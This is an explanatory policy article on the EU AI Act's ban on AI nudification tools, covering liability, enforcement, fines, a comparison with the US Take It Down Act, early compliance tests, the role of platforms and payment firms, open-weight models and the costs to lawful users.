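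A company may not offer a system in the EU if it intends the system to produce this material. It also may not offer a system that foreseeably and repeatably produces the material without major technical changes, unless it has taken adequate measures to prevent this and to correct misuse. A general image editor can therefore stay on the market if its safeguards are adequate.

The regulation lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and detecting abusive users. Developers use the same kinds of control against hacking and weapons development. A company can choose among them, but the safeguards it chooses must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways. This standard should rise as the best companies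 improve their filters, which puts pressure on the laxest companies within the EU's reach.

A company that sells a tool for making nude images needs a reliable way to collect and prove the consent of the person shown. Most of the big sites seem to rely on a checkbox or a pop-up warning. A ticked box is unlikely to be enough, because it records only the user's claim that the person consented.

The ban would not cover many of the images that caused the outcry over Grok, because it excludes realistic pictures of a partly undressed person if no intimate parts are visible and nothing sexually explicit is happening. A system that makes only pictures like a fake of a classmate in a bikini would usually remain legal under the ban, even though such pictures can be deeply humiliating.

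### Who is liable

The ban applies to companies that provide an AI system. It also applies to "deployers", who use one, but only if they use it to make the prohibited material. Stanciuc takes this to cover anyone who uses an app that way. That seems too broad, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional activity. A teenager who uses an app at home to undress a classmate in a photo probably doesn't break the AI Act, although he may break his country's criminal law.

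| Who | Position under the ban | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of a nudification site | Liable, because the site exists to make this material | May be anonymous or outside the EU |
| Company with a general image tool, such as Grok | Liable if its safeguards are inadequate | Deciding what is adequate |
| Developer of an open-weight image model | Same test, but corrective duties depend partly on how it released the model | Can't correct copies that people have downloaded |
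| Someone who removes a model's safeguards and releases the result | Liable as the provider of a new system | Often anonymous |
| App store or search engine | Not directly liable for other companies' apps, but has duties under the DSA | Apps can hide their purpose |
| Payment firm | Not directly liable | No specific duty to check what it supports |
| Private user | Probably not liable | The evidence may be only on the user's own device |

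National authorities will enforce most of the ban, including against most small sites. The Commission's AI Office handles systems built into the largest platforms, such as Grok on X, and those whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. Some national authorities are barely ready. Germany's has more than 40 new posts for all its AI work, according to Köver. Ireland's AI office was five months old when the ban began, and Austria had not yet named an authority, according to *Schilling/Grüne* (2026), a press release from the Austrian Greens. Victims can also complain or go to court themselves, as the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* explains.

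The maximum fine for a large company is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A site with €1 million in yearly sales would face a fine of at most €70,000, which could be less than its profit, so an order to take the service off the market matters more than the fine.

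### How the US law differs

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, targets the sharing of intimate images instead of the tools that make them. It criminalizes publishing an intimate image of someone without their consent, including a realistic AI fake, with up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim.

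The American law leaves the apps legal and doesn't punish someone who makes a fake and keeps it private. It also depends on victims finding the images, usually after other people have seen them. But it applies whichever model produced the image, so an offender can't avoid it by switching to another app or a downloaded model.

*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU has no fixed removal deadline like this one. However, a 2024 EU directive requires member states to make sharing such fakes a crime by June 2027. A ban on tools and a removal rule work well together, since the ban can prevent some images and the rule can limit the damage from the rest.

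### The first day of the ban

On the morning of December 2, Mantzarlis found nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites still accessible in Germany and Italy. The tenth, which operated under Estonian law, appeared to be offline, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). This first-day count measures how many operators complied voluntarily, not what enforcement will achieve.

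Mantzarlis also tested ten sites with an AI-generated picture of a person who doesn't exist, to avoid harming anyone. None of the sites rejected the picture because of its content, and six showed a nude result for free. These results don't prove a violation, because the law protects only identifiable real people. Mantzarlis recommends giving regulators either a view of how a site processes uploads or real photos that volunteers have donated for testing, because they need one or the other to find out whether the site would refuse a real person's photo.

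The ten sites had over 38 million visits in October 2026, including 6.3 million from the EU. Even if every site blocked all EU visitors, about five-sixths of the traffic would remain, and some Europeans would still reach the sites through a VPN. The ban could do more if it made the sites unprofitable or cut them off from companies they depend on.

### Companies that nudification sites depend on

Most of these sites need other companies to bring in customers, take payments and keep the site running. On the first day, the Commission used the DSA to ask Google, Apple and Meta how they prevent nudification apps from spreading through their app stores, search results and social networks. Going through these companies is probably quicker than pursuing every operator, because there are far fewer of them and they have offices and money in Europe.

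Technology companies' voluntary efforts have had mixed results. Meta blocked searches for terms such as "nudify" and sued a company that advertised such tools. Yet Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted at least 9,156 ads for 11 nudification tools on Facebook and Instagram in the autumn of 2025. Five of the top sites used the internet company Cloudflare, and six let people log in with a Google account. The Fuller Project reports that Google promised in 2024 to remove or bury links to these sites, but that the Danish organisation Digitalt Ansvar later found it was lagging behind.

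Evidence conflicts on whether app stores keep nudification apps out. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation that fights online abuse, found no apps in Apple's or Google's store made specifically for creating nude images, and concluded that the stores had successfully banned them. Indicator reported at about the same time that nudification tools often had apps in both stores. Both may be right if the apps present themselves as ordinary photo editors. A store can easily remove an app called an "undresser", but it has to test an app listed as a photo editor to learn whether it makes nude images.

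Shultz and colleagues want the EU to require app stores, payment firms, hosts and the companies that register web addresses to check their customers for this kind of abuse. The British government plans to go further and advise internet providers to block sites that refuse to remove intimate images, according to Digital Watch. Blocking can restrict access to a site whose operator ignores European fines, but a determined visitor can get around it.

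### What earlier takedowns achieved

San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 popular nudification sites in 2024. By June 2025, ten of the sites had gone offline or stopped serving Californians. In October 2025, Italy's data protection authority barred Clothoff, a well-known nudification service, from processing Italians' data, according to MLex's *Clothoff fake nudity AI tool banned from using Italian users' personal data* (2025).

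These actions don't seem to have reduced overall demand. Indicator found that traffic to ten leading sites rose by 4% in the six months to October 2025, to more than 10 million visits a month. The ten largest sites had almost four times as many visits a year later, but they may not be the same ten, so the increase is hard to interpret. Total visits also don't show what would have happened without the lawsuits.

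Search engines can also keep listing a site's pages after it has been taken down. Shultz and colleagues searched for the names of all 720 MEPs on 200 websites that carried deepfake pornography or similar material. For 26 MEPs, the search engine still listed pages on websites that were no longer online, for instance because the authorities had seized the address. They recommend that search engines automatically remove every result for a seized site.

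The evidence is better on what happens when a platform removes the models themselves. In May 2025 Civitai, a site where people share image models, stopped hosting models that imitate real people. Pressure from payment companies forced the change after years of criticism had failed to. Within two months, 404 Media found that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face. An Oxford study had earlier counted almost 35,000 of them, most on Civitai, so perhaps one in seven reappeared on Hugging Face. Others may have moved to less visible places.

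### Models on private computers

Hugging Face is an example of how hard it is to control the models behind the apps. Its rules forbid non-consensual sexual images, but the research group AI Forensics audited its "Spaces", small apps that let visitors run a model on the site, and found that only 3% moderated their own output, according to The Next Web. Hugging Face could still require filters on Spaces because they run on its site.

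Holding people responsible for the altered models they release is sensible in theory but does little about anonymous releases or private use. Police can still investigate if nudified pictures appear online or a victim comes forward.

The ban's effect will probably depend on how determined users are. A boy who wants to humiliate a classmate may give up if easy-to-use websites disappear. Someone who collects child sexual abuse material already takes serious legal risks and has a strong reason to learn to run a model at home. For these collectors, the ban adds little to existing criminal law.

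Even partial coverage can be valuable because, unlike a biological attack, each fake nude mainly harms the person it shows. If the ban prevents half of the images, it prevents roughly half of the harm, provided the users it stops don't go elsewhere.

### What lawful users lose

The ban restricts lawful users less than the controls on biology or hacking do, because hardly anyone has a good reason to make a realistic nude picture of an identifiable person who hasn't agreed to it. Consent separates most legitimate uses from abuse, and the law can require it directly.

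The regulation also still allows many ordinary uses. Artists may create nudes of imaginary people and unrealistic nude cartoons of real people. Photographers may adjust the brightness or background of an existing nude if they don't expose more of the body. Doctors may use AI to produce images of a patient's body with consent, or without it in an emergency. Virtual changing rooms for clothes shops remain legal if they don't expose intimate parts without consent.

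A cautious company will still block some legitimate uses. A filter can't detect from a photo whether the person consented, so the company will block edits that undress any real person, even when the user is an adult performer editing her own pictures or a patient who wants to preview reconstructive surgery. The filter may also block some medical images and classical paintings by mistake. But these users keep the rest of the tool, and a specialised service that checks consent could make the blocked edits.

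AlgorithmWatch has warned that making open-weight developers liable for every possible misuse would hamper research and leave the market to a few large companies, Köver reports. The law partly addresses this concern by covering only material that a model can produce "without requiring significant technical modification". It is unclear whether an hour of retraining would count as significant. If it does, developers can release models that others will quickly convert into nudification tools; otherwise, they may have to keep nude images out of the training data.

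Stability AI tried that with Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. Users complained that the new model drew human bodies badly, and many stayed with the older version, which they had already downloaded. Two weeks later the company released version 2.1 with a looser filter.
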